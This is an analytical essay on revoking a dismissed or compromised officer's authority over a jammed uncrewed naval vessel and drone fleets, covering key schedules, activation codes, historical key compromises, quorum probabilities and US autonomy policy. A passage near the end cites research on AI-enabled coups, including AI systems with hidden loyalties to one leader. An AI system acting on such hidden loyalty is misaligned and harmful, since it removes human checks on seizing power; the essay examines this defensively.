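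The German navy used the cue word "Andromeda" to change its cipher settings in August 1943, after German intelligence heard from a source in the US Navy Department that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats. The German navy's security staff ruled out continuous codebreaking and suspected that the Allies had recovered cipher material from a sunken submarine. In fact the Allies were solving the settings by cryptanalysis, and from September new American machines let them do so reliably. The change was designed for a stolen list of settings, so getting it to the fleet quickly did not fix the problem.

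A cryptographic hash can remove the weakness of the envelope. Before departure, headquarters picks a random 128-bit cue word *w* and stores only its hash, *H*(*w*), on the vessel. The vessel hashes any word it receives and ends the officer's authority if the result matches the stored hash. A captor who reads the vessel's memory does not learn the word. The method is similar to the "no" values in Micali's scheme, and it still works if the signature algorithm fails.

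A cue word is also short enough to send very slowly, which makes it harder to jam. At 1 bit per second, it takes just over two minutes to send. At the same transmitter power, each bit has 2,400 times as much energy as it would on a 2,400 bit-per-second link, so a jammer needs roughly 2,400 times the power to drown it out. If a revocation were signed with ML-DSA-87, the signature alone would take more than ten hours to send at that speed.

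Anyone who learns the word can remove the vessel's commander. Headquarters should give each vessel a different word, so that one leak cannot disable the fleet, and should never tell the officer the word.

### Activation codes in vehicle networks

Designers of vehicle networks have developed the opposite condition, in which a credential stays unusable until a code arrives. A car signs its messages under changing pseudonyms to prevent tracking, and it may need 20 to 100 certificates a week, according to Silva (2023) in *ACPC*. Issuers would like to supply these years ahead because many cars have poor connections, but a revoked car would then have years of valid certificates.

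Verheul, Hicks and Garcia, in *IFAL*, solve this by issuing the certificates for a car's whole life but withholding part of the private keys:

1. A secure chip in the car generates a private key *k* and the matching public key *P*.
2. The issuer divides the car's life into periods and picks a random secret *c*<sub>*j*</sub> for each period *j*.
3. For certificate *i* in that period, it uses the secret to compute a number *f*(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>, *i*) and multiplies *P* by it. The result is the certificate's public key.
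4. The issuer signs all the certificates and gives them to the car, but keeps the secrets.
5. Shortly before each period, it arranges for the car to receive *c*<sub>*j*</sub>, the activation code. The car can then sign with the matching private key, *f*(*c*<sub>*j*</sub>, *i*) × *k*.

To revoke the car's credentials, the issuer stops supplying codes, and the car can't sign anything once the current period ends. A code is 128 bits long, so it fits in a text message, and a mechanic can type it in during a service. Verheul and colleagues estimate that sending a day's worth of five-minute certificates would take 308 text messages. A car whose credentials haven't been revoked also loses the ability to sign if it misses its code, and other cars then ignore its warnings.

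IFAL sends each car its own code. BCAM and its successor ACPC broadcast codes to everyone at once, so the cars need only a receiver. According to Silva, a manager generates the codes from a tree of hashes. The manager picks a random number for the top of the tree and hashes it with two different labels to get two more numbers. It does the same with each new number until there is one number, or code, for each car. Anyone who has a number in the tree can compute everything below it but nothing above it or to the side.

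With eight cars, numbered 0 to 7, and none revoked, the manager broadcasts the top number and every car computes its own code. To revoke car 4, the manager broadcasts three numbers instead: one that covers cars 0 to 3, one that covers cars 6 and 7, and the code for car 5. Car 4 cannot compute its code from these, even with help from the other seven. In general, revoking *r* cars out of *n* takes on average about

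*r* log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/*r*)

numbers. For 10 revoked officers in a force of 1,024, that is 67 numbers of 16 bytes, or about 1.1 kB.

BCAM and ACPC differ mainly in privacy. In BCAM, the manager encrypts each car's certificates a second time and so learns which ones belong to the same car. ACPC builds the code into the original encryption key, so the manager never handles the certificates. In both, the manager can restore a wrongly revoked car by including it in the next broadcast, without issuing new certificates. A navy could use this to suspend an officer while it investigates a suspected theft.

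The proposed periods are far too long for a warship. In Silva's example, periods last three weeks and activation codes are sent out a week early, so a revoked car may be able to sign for up to four weeks. Scopelliti and colleagues criticise activation codes for this delay.

A navy could use daily periods and send the codes to the officer, not the vessel. An officer dismissed at noon on day 10 would have a code that worked until midnight, an exposure of 12 hours. This is about as good as the 11 hours that hourly tokens gave, and likewise does not depend on the vessel's link. If headquarters sent codes a day early, the officer would also have the code for day 11, raising the exposure to 36 hours. A copied key is useless on later days without their codes. The vessel still needs a reliable clock to reject certificates from past days.

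Codes can also unlock software on board. The navy could encrypt the vessel's weapon-control software separately for each week and send the code at the start of the week. A captor can defeat a lease by altering the software that checks the date, but altering software would not let the captor decrypt next week's version without its code. However, the captor could keep a copy of anything the vessel had already decrypted, so this method protects future powers better than current ones.

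### Key changes announced in advance

A spacecraft may have long gaps between planned contacts, and long delays during them, so it cannot query a server whenever it needs to check a key. In *Architecture for Delay-Tolerant Key Administration*, Burleigh, Horres and colleagues (2018) propose sending keys to every node before they are needed, with each key set to take effect at a specified future time.

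1. A key owner signs a new public key and its effective time with the present key, and sends them to a group of key agents.
2. The agents agree on a numbered bulletin that lists new keys, replacements and revocations.
3. They encode the bulletin as overlapping pieces, and each agent signs and sends its share. In the draft's example there are eight agents, and a node needs pieces from at least five.
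4. The node rebuilds the bulletin and checks it against a hash. If the check fails, it leaves out the pieces from one agent at a time, which can reveal a compromised agent.
5. The node stores the new keys and starts to use each one when its own clock reaches the effective time.

The bulletin numbers help reveal losses. A node that has bulletins 10 and 12 can tell that it missed 11 and request it. But if a jammer blocks 11 and everything after it, the numbers the node has received contain no gap, so it can't detect the loss from them.

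An owner can schedule several key replacements in advance, but the draft doesn't make clear whether a revocation can be scheduled too. A human operator decides when to revoke a key. The revocation's entry in the bulletin has a field for an effective time, but the draft doesn't explain whether this can postpone the revocation or only helps identify the key. Burleigh and colleagues last revised the draft in August 2018. It has since expired, and the design never became a standard.

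The patrol vessel could leave port with a bulletin that replaces the officer's first key with a second at the start of day 15. An officer dismissed at noon on day 10 would lose command 108 hours later, even if no message reached the vessel. Headquarters would have to keep the second private key until day 15 and give it only to whoever then held the post. A loyal officer would keep command without interruption, provided that headquarters could reach the officer to hand over the key.

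The navy would need to change the draft's rule for choosing the key that checks a message. Under that rule, a node chooses the key by the time the sender created the message, which makes sense when messages take hours to arrive. But a dismissed officer could use the first key on day 20 and date the order day 14. The vessel should instead choose the key by the time of arrival and allow only a short margin for delivery.

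### A rule set for the patrol vessel

The conditions can work together. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

1. **Clock:** Use the vessel's own clock for every rule, and let only headquarters' signed time correct it. If the clock stops, accept only orders signed by headquarters until it is right again.
2. **Silence:** Accept the officer's weapons orders for 24 hours after the last renewal and course orders for 72.
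3. **End date:** End the officer's authority on day 45 or when the officer's appointment legally expires, whichever comes first.
4. **Key change:** At the start of day 15, replace the officer's first key with the second.
5. **Count:** Between contacts, accept 20 points' worth of orders, at one point for a course change and ten for a weapons order. After 10 points, try every available link.
6. **Place:** Outside the patrol area, plus a margin of 10 miles, accept only the officer's orders to turn back. Widen the margin by a mile for each day without a reliable position.
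7. **Cue word:** End the officer's authority permanently if the cue word arrives.
8. **Changes:** Accept changes to these rules only from headquarters, and only with a higher version number than the present set.

Any one rule can end or restrict the officer's authority, so each added rule raises the risk of a misfire. If five rules each misfired independently on 2% of missions, nearly 10% of missions would have at least one misfire. The designers should leave out any rule that does not reduce harm enough to justify the misfires it adds.

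**A jammed link.** The vessel last renewed the officer's authority at 06:00 on day 10, and the navy dismisses the officer at noon. After that, the officer can still give weapons orders for 18 hours and course orders for 66. The points allow one weapons order and ten course changes, or a similar mix, and the place rule keeps the vessel near its patrol area. Headquarters can try to end the officer's authority sooner by broadcasting the cue word slowly. If an enemy jams a loyal officer's vessel, the officer loses the same powers on the same schedule, but the patrol continues. The key change on day 15 matters only as a backstop if somebody at headquarters has forgotten to stop the renewals.

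If the vessel relied on satellite positions alone, an enemy with no key could remove the loyal officer from command by transmitting false signals that place the vessel 50 miles outside its area. The inertial navigator shows that the vessel has not moved 50 miles, so the vessel disregards the satellites. After 20 days without trusted satellite positions, the inertial position may be 20 miles out, and the margin has grown to 30 miles. A dismissed officer with a valid key could then take the vessel considerably further than the navy intended.

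**An extended lawful mission.** On day 25 the navy extends the mission from 30 days to 40. The end date of day 45 already allows for this. Setting a late end date adds little risk here because the silence rule will normally stop a dismissed officer much sooner. But if the officer's appointment expires on day 35, the vessel needs a signed extension, which a boat can deliver just as it can a token. If no boat can reach the vessel, it stops taking the officer's orders on day 35 and continues its last lawful task.

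If the navy had known before departure that it would replace the officer on day 10, it could have loaded that date and had no exposure. With a sudden dismissal, it has no date to load. While the link works, an ordinary revocation arrives at the next contact and the rules are hardly needed. Under jamming, the revocation can't arrive, and the vessel keeps obeying a dismissed officer who stays inside the area, within the points and within the 66 hours, because the officer has broken no rule.

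## Military key changes, captured equipment and drone fleets

Armed forces expect to lose equipment to the enemy, so they replace their keys on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects a theft. They also have a faster procedure for known losses. Most of these keys are shared secrets. Every radio on a network uses the same key to encrypt messages and recognise friends, so an enemy who captures one radio can read the network's messages and impersonate any radio on it. The patrol vessel, by contrast, holds only the public half of the officer's key, so an enemy who captures it cannot use that key to impersonate the officer.

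### The life of a military key

A military key is valid for a fixed period, often a day. A ship carries the keys for the days or months ahead, and its operators switch to the next one at a set time, without waiting for a message. They then destroy the old key, because an enemy who has recorded their messages could use it to read them.

A unit with 30 daily keys can stay out for 30 days, but if the enemy captures it on day 10, the enemy also gets the 20 keys that have not yet taken effect. The activation codes designed for cars would reduce this loss by letting the unit carry its future keys locked, but a jammed unit could not unlock them.

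If an enemy may have a key, the authority that controls it orders an emergency replacement, called supersession. The next key comes into force early, or the authority distributes a new one. Each of these procedures works differently for a unit that has lost contact:

| Procedure | Unit in contact | Unit out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled change | Switches at the set time | Does the same until its stock of keys runs out |
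| Emergency replacement | Drops the old key and loads the new one | Keeps using the old key, which the enemy may have and its friends have dropped |
| Rekeying by radio | Receives the new key in encrypted form | Receives nothing and needs rekeying when it returns |
| Erasure on capture | The crew, a sensor or a remote command can start it | Only the crew or a sensor on board can start it |

Rekeying by radio relies on a second key. Before departure, a technician loads radio *i* with the network's current key and with a key-encrypting key, *E*<sub>*i*</sub>, which it uses only to receive other keys. To replace the network key, the control station sends each radio

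Encrypt(*E*<sub>*i*</sub>, new network key)

and the radio decrypts the message, stores the new key and acknowledges it. To exclude a captured radio, the station sends the new key to all the others. This works only if each radio has its own key-encrypting key, because with a shared one the captured radio could read the new key too. In a network of 200 radios, the station therefore has to send 199 messages.

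The acknowledgements show the station which radios missed the change. A jammed radio can rejoin later because it still has its own key-encrypting key, but the station must first make sure that nobody captured the radio while it was silent.

### The USS *Pueblo*

North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, a US Navy intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. According to the National Security Agency's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), the ship carried printed key lists for January, February and March for five networks. The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher equipment. They attacked it with sledgehammers and a fire axe but left most of the pieces on the deck. They could not say exactly which keys they had destroyed, so the NSA had to assume that North Korea had all of them.

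The day after the capture, everyone who held keys for the three main cipher systems received an order to stop using them. New keys replaced those for February and March, so the capture exposed no messages from those months. It did expose messages that anyone had sent with the captured keys from 1 to 24 January.

Users of the captured tactical codes and authentication systems received a weaker order, to "minimize usage" until replacements arrived. An authentication system lets a unit check that a caller on the radio is friendly. Replacement was complete by 1 March, so for up to 37 days some units may have relied on a check that the enemy could pass. This was a form of soft-fail, probably chosen because a doubtful check seemed better than none. The patrol vessel's designers would make the same choice if they let it accept low-risk orders under a key of uncertain status.

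The ship also still had keys for November and December 1967. Navy rules required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, so both sets were overdue. The navy had mailed the ship a list of keys to destroy, but the post office returned it undelivered. The rules required the officer in charge of the keys to destroy them on time even if no list came. Officials ashore assumed the officer had done so and did not review the messages from those two months.

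They learned otherwise only when the crew came home eleven months later. By then, NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) explains, much of the broadcast material no longer existed, so nobody could assess the damage. An uncrewed vessel could delete expired keys automatically, but headquarters should still assume that a captured vessel holds every key it received and has not confirmed deleting.

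NSA was much less worried about the cipher machines, which it had designed to stay secure in enemy hands as long as the enemy had no current keys. Its February assessment said the communist states were unlikely to have the keys, but in July 1969 the agency warned that knowing how the machines worked would help an enemy exploit keys obtained by spying.

### The Walker spy ring

The Soviet Union had been buying key lists since 1967 from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist. After Walker retired in 1976, he got more through Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was still serving. The ring lasted until 1985, when the FBI arrested Walker after a tip from his former wife.

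The navy kept changing its keys on schedule during that time, but the ring copied the new lists too. Nobody ordered an emergency replacement because nobody knew of the leak.

Changing keys often limits the damage from a single theft, but does little against a thief who can also get the next key. Short leases on the patrol vessel have the same weakness, because a spy in the office that renews them could keep a stolen credential valid indefinitely. Walker could photograph a printed list, which suggests keeping the private key in a chip that signs orders but never releases the key, so that it can't be photographed. A spy could still sign orders with the chip, but only while they had access to it.

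### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) made the official damage assessment public.

The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* found that the crew had thrown about 95% of the sensitive keys and codebooks out of the aircraft. Sixteen keys and codebooks remained on board, and the crew tore up the paper by hand. U.S. experts showed they could reassemble key tape torn the same way, and China kept some of the pieces.

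Electronic erasure worked better. The crew wiped the keys from all 16 cipher devices left on board by overwriting the memory several times, and the investigators considered those keys unrecoverable. The navy also owned portable devices that could have stored the paper keys electronically and erased them quickly, but the crew had not brought one.

The United States replaced every exposed key except one within 15 hours of the landing. China could at most have read some Pacific messages from 31 March and 1 April, if it had recorded them and reassembled the torn keys. Traffic was light because it was a weekend. The capture of the *Pueblo* had exposed more than three weeks of messages under its January keys, plus those from November and December. The exposure in 2001 was shorter partly because military keys by then normally changed daily, and partly because the crew had got rid of nearly a month's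 worth of future keys.

The exception was a worldwide Global Positioning System (GPS) key that military receivers used to check that satellite signals were genuine. About 250,000 users held it, including some in allied countries, and nobody had ever replaced it worldwide in an emergency. Replacing it took until 12 April. Until then, China could have used the key to send false signals to receivers, although the investigators found no sign that it did.

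US Space Command controlled the key. Its main lesson from earlier operations in Europe was to distribute the next keys in advance, so that an emergency requires only a short instruction to switch. But a ship still has to receive that instruction, and one out of contact during those 15 hours could have kept using an old key after everyone else had dropped it.

The response was also fast because the loss was obvious. If the patrol vessel went silent, headquarters might not know for days whether an enemy had captured it or only jammed it. The navy could replace the network keys that the vessel shares with the fleet after every long silence, since the rest of the fleet can switch without it, but the vessel would need new keys each time it returned.

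Automatic erasure helps protect the vessel's own secrets, such as its network keys and the private key that identifies it. It adds little protection to the officer's public key, which is not secret. If a faulty sensor erased that key at sea, the vessel would have no commander whose orders it could verify.

### Certificates in tactical networks

Certificates could reduce the military's dependence on shared keys by giving each person and device a separate key, but revoking a certificate requires connectivity and bandwidth. For this reason, *Identity Management without Revocation* (Fongen, 2010), a paper from Norway's defence research institute, calls revocation in mobile and tactical networks a hard problem.

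Revocation is harder in coalitions because each member country manages its own identities and access rules but wants to offer services to the others. Suppose a Norwegian vessel accepts orders from a Danish officer whom Denmark then dismisses. The revocation has to get from Denmark's issuer to Norway and then to the vessel, and if either step fails, the officer can still command the vessel. A short-lived credential would expire without a revocation message, but it would need regular renewal.

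*Federated Identity Management in a Tactical Multi-Domain Network* (Fongen, 2011) describes a prototype that handles both authentication and access control, with simplified protocols that use the network as little as possible. This suits a slow or intermittent link. On a fully jammed link, even very small messages are lost, so the vessel would still need a rule for what to do when it receives nothing.

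*Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network* offers one such rule for networks in which radios relay messages to one another without a base station. A radio that lacks the latest revocation list can still communicate, but at a lower security level. The design also protects against false revocations, which an enemy could otherwise use to cut off loyal users. On the patrol vessel, a lower security level could mean accepting orders to turn back but not orders to fire. The designers would have to decide this before departure. The US Navy in effect made a similar decision under pressure when it told units to make less use of codes that had been captured.

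Other work has tried to spread revocations faster. Reidt and Wolthusen (2007) simulated military units moving over realistic terrain and looked for ways to get revocations to every node quickly and with few messages, even if some of the nodes responsible for issuing them were compromised. These goals conflict because reaching the last few nodes usually requires many repeated messages. Sending more messages also cannot inform a node that is completely out of contact.

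### Drones that miss a revocation broadcast

Two 2026 designs for drone fleets announce revocations by broadcast. A drone that misses the broadcast goes wrong in a different way in each.

Yadav, Dixit and Kasbekar (2026), in *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication*, identify each drone partly by tiny manufacturing variations in one of its chips, which nobody can copy to another chip. An enemy who captures the whole drone has the genuine chip, however, so the fleet still needs a way to exclude it:

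1. The ground station adds the captured drone to its revocation list and raises a counter.
2. It signs a message that contains the drone's identity and the new count.
3. It encrypts the signed message with a key shared by the whole fleet and broadcasts it.
4. Each drone that receives the message decrypts it, checks the signature and adds the identity to its own list.
5. At the next change of the shared key, the station gives the new key to every drone except the captured one.

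A drone that misses the broadcast keeps accepting the captured drone, because two drones can authenticate each other without the ground station. As with the numbered bulletins for spacecraft, a gap in the count could reveal that a message was missed, but the scheme has no rule for requesting it.

A drone that also misses the key change while out of contact cannot read later revocations, because the station encrypts them with the new key. Under the scheme, drones discard any message they cannot decrypt, so this drone would throw away genuine revocations, even if another drone relayed them, until it got the new key from the ground station. The designers could fix this by sending revocations unencrypted, since the signature already prevents forgery, but an enemy could then see which drones the fleet had excluded.

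The scheme also does not explain how drones that do receive the broadcast would match the identities on their lists to the drones they encounter. The lists contain permanent identities, but drones identify themselves to each other with temporary names, made by hashing the identity with a counter. A drone could hash each listed identity with every plausible counter value and compare the results with the name it receives. At the speed Yadav and colleagues assume for a small processor, 10,000 hashes would take about 46 milliseconds.

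An automated prover checked that session keys and chip secrets stay secret and that nobody can impersonate a drone to the ground station. The model covers enrolment and authentication with the station but not revocation, so it cannot show what happens to a drone that misses a revocation.

In the other scheme, an honest drone that misses the broadcast is locked out. *P3CDA* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents this scheme for drones that fly between areas run by different authorities. Like EVOKE, it uses an accumulator, a single value against which a ground station checks the token each drone carries.

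Ordinary numbers can show how it works, although the real scheme uses points on an elliptic curve so that the authority's secret stays hidden:

1. The authority's secret is 3 and the accumulator is 60. An honest drone has the number 2 and a captured drone has the number 1.
2. The honest drone's token is 60 / (3 + 2) = 12. A ground station checks that 12 × (3 + 2) equals the accumulator, 60.
3. To revoke the captured drone, the authority divides the accumulator by (3 + 1), which makes it 15. It broadcasts the new value and the captured drone's number.
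4. The honest drone computes a new token from the broadcast, (12 − 15) / (1 − 2) = 3. This passes, because 3 × (3 + 2) = 15.
5. The captured drone cannot do the same, because the formula would make it divide by 1 − 1, which is zero.

If the honest drone misses the broadcast, it still presents 12. The ground station calculates 12 × 5 = 60, which doesn't match 15, so it refuses the drone. A ground station that missed the update still has 60 as its accumulator, so it accepts the captured drone and refuses any honest drone that has updated its token.

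Drones could miss updates even without jamming, because the authority broadcasts each revocation within its own area and the scheme is meant to let drones travel to other areas. A drone can catch up by applying the missed updates in order. Each one requires two calculations of about 4 milliseconds on the small computer that Hou and colleagues used, so 100 updates would take less than a second. The drone could also log in again with its home authority to get a new token. Both remedies require contact, and the scheme has no procedure for noticing and requesting missed updates.

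The team timed registration, login, authentication and the renewal of temporary names, and used a prover to check the security of the first three. They did not test revocation or a drone that had missed a revocation.

### Revoking a drone and revoking its commander

Both schemes revoke drones, and the other machines in the system enforce the revocation, as they would if the patrol vessel's own credential were revoked. If 18 of the other 20 drones in a fleet receive the revocation, the captured drone can deceive only the remaining two.

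The same two drones are a more serious problem if the fleet's commander has been dismissed, because they will still carry out the commander's new orders and the other 18 cannot refuse for them. If each of 20 drones independently has a 90% chance of receiving a broadcast, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%.

Neither scheme covers a dismissed officer or a seized headquarters. In Yadav and colleagues' scheme, drones trust revocations signed by the ground station but cannot revoke the station's own key. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took control of a working station could deny service to every drone, and they leave such attacks to future research. Hou and colleagues assume that attackers cannot get the central authority's private key. These limits are reasonable for research on captured drones.

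Rekeying the fleet by radio would help only partly. Drones that received the new network key could no longer read messages from a dismissed commander who had only the old one. But the commander could still reach any drone that missed the change, and the rest of the fleet could not, because that drone would still be using the old key.

The informed drones can help by passing the signed revocation to any neighbour they meet. They can also refuse to relay the dismissed commander's orders, which would force the commander to contact each uninformed drone directly. But a drone flying alone within range of the commander's radio gets no such help, and whether it obeys depends on its own rules.

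## Who may revoke, and what happens to orders and authority afterwards

Revocation works just as well against a loyal commander as against a dismissed officer. A small group that controls the navy's revocation office can cancel the loyal commander's key, and every vessel that receives the message will stop obeying that commander. The group can also protect an accomplice by leaving the accomplice's key valid, which requires no message.

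If the group's signatures can only cancel keys, it can leave a fleet without a commander, but if they can also certify a replacement, it can take the fleet over. The navy should therefore give the two powers to different people, or at least require more signatures to appoint a commander than to remove one.

### Revocation in a coup

Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners isolated President Gorbachev at his holiday home and cut his communications, including the link to his nuclear briefcase. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because the special forces unit meant to storm the Russian parliament building did not attack.

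Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful AI. For armed forces, they recommend buying from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Control of revocation should count towards that limit, because someone who commands no vessels but can cancel any commander's key can decide which commanders keep control of theirs.

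A machine that could recognise an unlawful order might refuse it, as a soldier would, but the patrol vessel only checks signatures. While jammed, it also receives less evidence about who lawfully governs than a sailor with a radio does.

The danger is limited with present forces, because uncrewed vessels need people to fuel, arm and repair them, and they cannot occupy a ministry. It grows as machines replace more of the force. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the next steps towards a US command for autonomous systems, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A single command could still use several sets of keys, but somebody will have to decide who holds them.

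### What US policy requires when contact is lost

The main US policy on these weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no rule for lost contact and specifies no fallback state. The closest rule requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else to end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A jammed weapon can't get that input, so if it can't finish within those limits, it must end the engagement. But the rule applies to the engagement, not the whole mission, and a vessel that stays within its limits of time and area can carry on.

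The 2012 version had a clause on lost contact for semi-autonomous weapons mounted on uncrewed platforms. These weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications failed, such a weapon could not select targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this clause and mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", in a list of causes. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the list also includes jamming and spoofing. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, though under the directive this does not mean never engaging targets.

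The directive does little to protect against a dismissed commander either. It requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, suited to the harm that unauthorized parties could do, which should help against a thief. However, it defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and this still covers a dismissed officer with a working key. It also calls for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, but a vessel that obeys a correctly signed order is working as its builders intended.

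The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, but that text still appears to be the latest public version.

The memorandum says no company or adversary may have the ability to disable a military AI system, or materially change it, without the federal government's knowledge and approval. A few months earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On the patrol vessel, the rule would stop a manufacturer from secretly keeping a revocation key, but it would not restrain government officials. The White House defines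 the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" pursuing a lawful objective, and the vessel can check who signed a designation but not whether it was proper.

Congress may go further. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or terminate an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Remote termination doesn't work over a jammed link. The navy would also have to guard the power to terminate as carefully as the power to revoke, because either could be used to disable a force.

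In a letter to Hegseth about the rushed update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, so that allies would restrict American access to their bases. A forged or stolen revocation that sent an armed vessel into a crowded harbour could serve that purpose.

### Self-signed notices and single revokers

Rivest thought that too few people had asked who, besides the owner, should be able to declare a key compromised. The owner can sign a "suicide note" in advance, declaring the key compromised, in case the key is later lost. A harder case is a customer, Bob, who pays for an online service and then gives his private key to friends so they can use it for free. The service has good evidence that the key is compromised, but Bob has no reason to sign a note. Rivest suggested that the service could require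 a signed note from Bob at the start and keep it in case it is needed.

A navy could do the same by having every officer sign a suicide note (a message revoking the officer's own key) on appointment and locking it in a safe. The navy could then revoke a dismissed officer's key without the officer's cooperation, and the vessel could check the note with the officer's public key, which it already has. But anyone who opened the safe could use the note, and nobody could tell from the note who had sent it. Rivest preferred a signed authorisation that lets a named party report the key as bad. This would show afterwards who was responsible for a wrongful revocation, though it would not prevent one.

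Headquarters could instead have one revoker with a separate key. This is quick and simple, but it gives one person control over whose orders the fleet accepts, and an enemy can bribe, threaten or deceive that person. A quorum, in which several keyholders must sign, spreads that risk.

| Method | After a theft | After a dismissal | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice signed with the officer's key | Works, whoever sends it | Works only if the officer signed one beforehand | A thief can remove the loyal commander |
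| One revoker | Works if the revoker acts | Works if the revoker acts | One person can remove a loyal commander or protect an accomplice |
| Three of five keyholders | Works if three act | Works if three act | Three can remove a loyal commander, or block a rightful revocation by refusing |

The navy could also combine the methods by splitting the officer's note into five coded shares, any three of which can rebuild it. This gives the navy a quorum without storing five more public keys on the vessel, but whoever rebuilds the note then has a complete copy.

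### How many keyholders should have to agree

Suppose there are five keyholders. During a mission, each has a 10% chance of being subverted, meaning that an enemy or a plotter can get that person's signature. When a revocation is rightful, each has a 30% chance of failing to sign it because of absence, a lost key, doubt or disloyalty. Assume for now that the keyholders behave independently of one another.

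With a quorum of *k*, a wrongful revocation succeeds if at least *k* keyholders are subverted:

P(wrongful revocation succeeds) = Σ<sub>*i*=*k*</sub><sup>5</sup> C(5, *i*) × 0.1<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.9<sup>5−*i*</sup>

Here C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from five. A rightful revocation fails if fewer than *k* help:

P(rightful revocation fails) = Σ<sub>*i*=0</sub><sup>*k*−1</sup> C(5, *i*) × 0.7<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.3<sup>5−*i*</sup>

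| Signatures required | Wrongful revocation succeeds | Rightful revocation fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 83.2% |

If the navy gives the two percentages equal weight, requiring two signatures is best. Three become better once a wrongful revocation counts for more than about 1.8 times as much as a failed rightful one, and four are worth requiring only if that ratio exceeds about 38. The weights have to reflect both how often each situation arises and how much harm it does.

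A quorum also takes time to assemble. If all five keyholders respond, each after a random delay that averages two hours, the first signature arrives after 24 minutes on average and the third after 94. The extra 70 minutes is short compared with a 12-hour wait for the vessel's next contact.

If renewing the officer's lease takes three signatures out of five, any three keyholders can end the officer's authority by not signing. The same rule would also make 16.3% of honest renewals fail, on a vessel that tries to renew about 60 times a mission. Renewing leases automatically and requiring a quorum to stop them makes more sense, but then whoever runs the automatic system can keep an accomplice in command. The navy could also let the quorum revoke that system's key.

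### Why independence is a poor assumption in a coup

The committee that tried to take over from Gorbachev in 1991 included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. A government choosing five keyholders might well have picked those offices. All five joined the plot because plotters recruit the people whose cooperation they need, and those people often already know and trust one another.

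A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose keyholders can be subverted only when there is a plot, that there is a plot during one mission in six, and that a plot subverts each keyholder with probability 0.6. Each keyholder's overall chance of subversion is still 0.6 ÷ 6, or 10%.

| Signatures required | Wrongful revocation succeeds, keyholders independent | Wrongful revocation succeeds, keyholders recruited by plots |
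|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.3% |

A quorum of three now fails 13 times as often as the independent model predicts. In that model, requiring three signatures instead of one greatly reduced the risk, but here it removes less than a third of it. Keyholders can also fail together when a revocation is rightful, because plotters can arrest several of them in one night or cut off the building where they all work.

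The navy can reduce the correlation by choosing keyholders who work in different places and who are appointed, and can be dismissed, by different people. Directive 3000.09 does not require this separation. It requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces field them, but all three work in the same department under the same secretary, whose deputy can waive the review in urgent cases.

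A judge or legislator would be more independent of a military plot, but would know less about whether a key had really been stolen. They might also be harder to reach at night, so the 30% failure rate would probably rise. The added independence seems worth the higher failure rate for permanent revocations and new appointments, which can usually wait a few hours.

### Orders signed before the revocation

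Even a rightful revocation leaves open what to do with orders already on their way. Suppose that at 10:00 on day 10 the officer signs an order to move the patrol north and sends it by boat, to arrive at 19:00. The navy dismisses the officer at noon. At 15:00 the officer signs another order, writes "10:00" on it and sends it by a faster boat. Both orders carry valid signatures and the same written time.

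An independent timestamp can separate them. Before sending an order, the officer's computer sends a digest of it to a timestamping service, which adds the current time *t* and signs the result with its own key, *sk*<sub>T</sub>:

stamp = Sign(*sk*<sub>T</sub>, *H*(order), *t*)

The vessel carries the service's public key and requires a stamp on every order. The stamp proves that the order existed by time *t*. The officer cannot get a 10:00 stamp at 15:00, and so can no longer backdate an order. The service receives only the order's digest, not its contents.

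An officer who expects to be dismissed could still have 50 orders stamped one morning and send them over the next three weeks. The vessel can prevent this by refusing any order stamped more than 12 hours earlier, which would make all 50 unusable by that evening. Without such an age limit, a timestamp hardly helps a jammed vessel, because it has not heard of the revocation and has no date to compare the stamp with. If the service also refuses to stamp orders from revoked keys, the stamp works much like the tokens that headquarters can issue to accompany orders.

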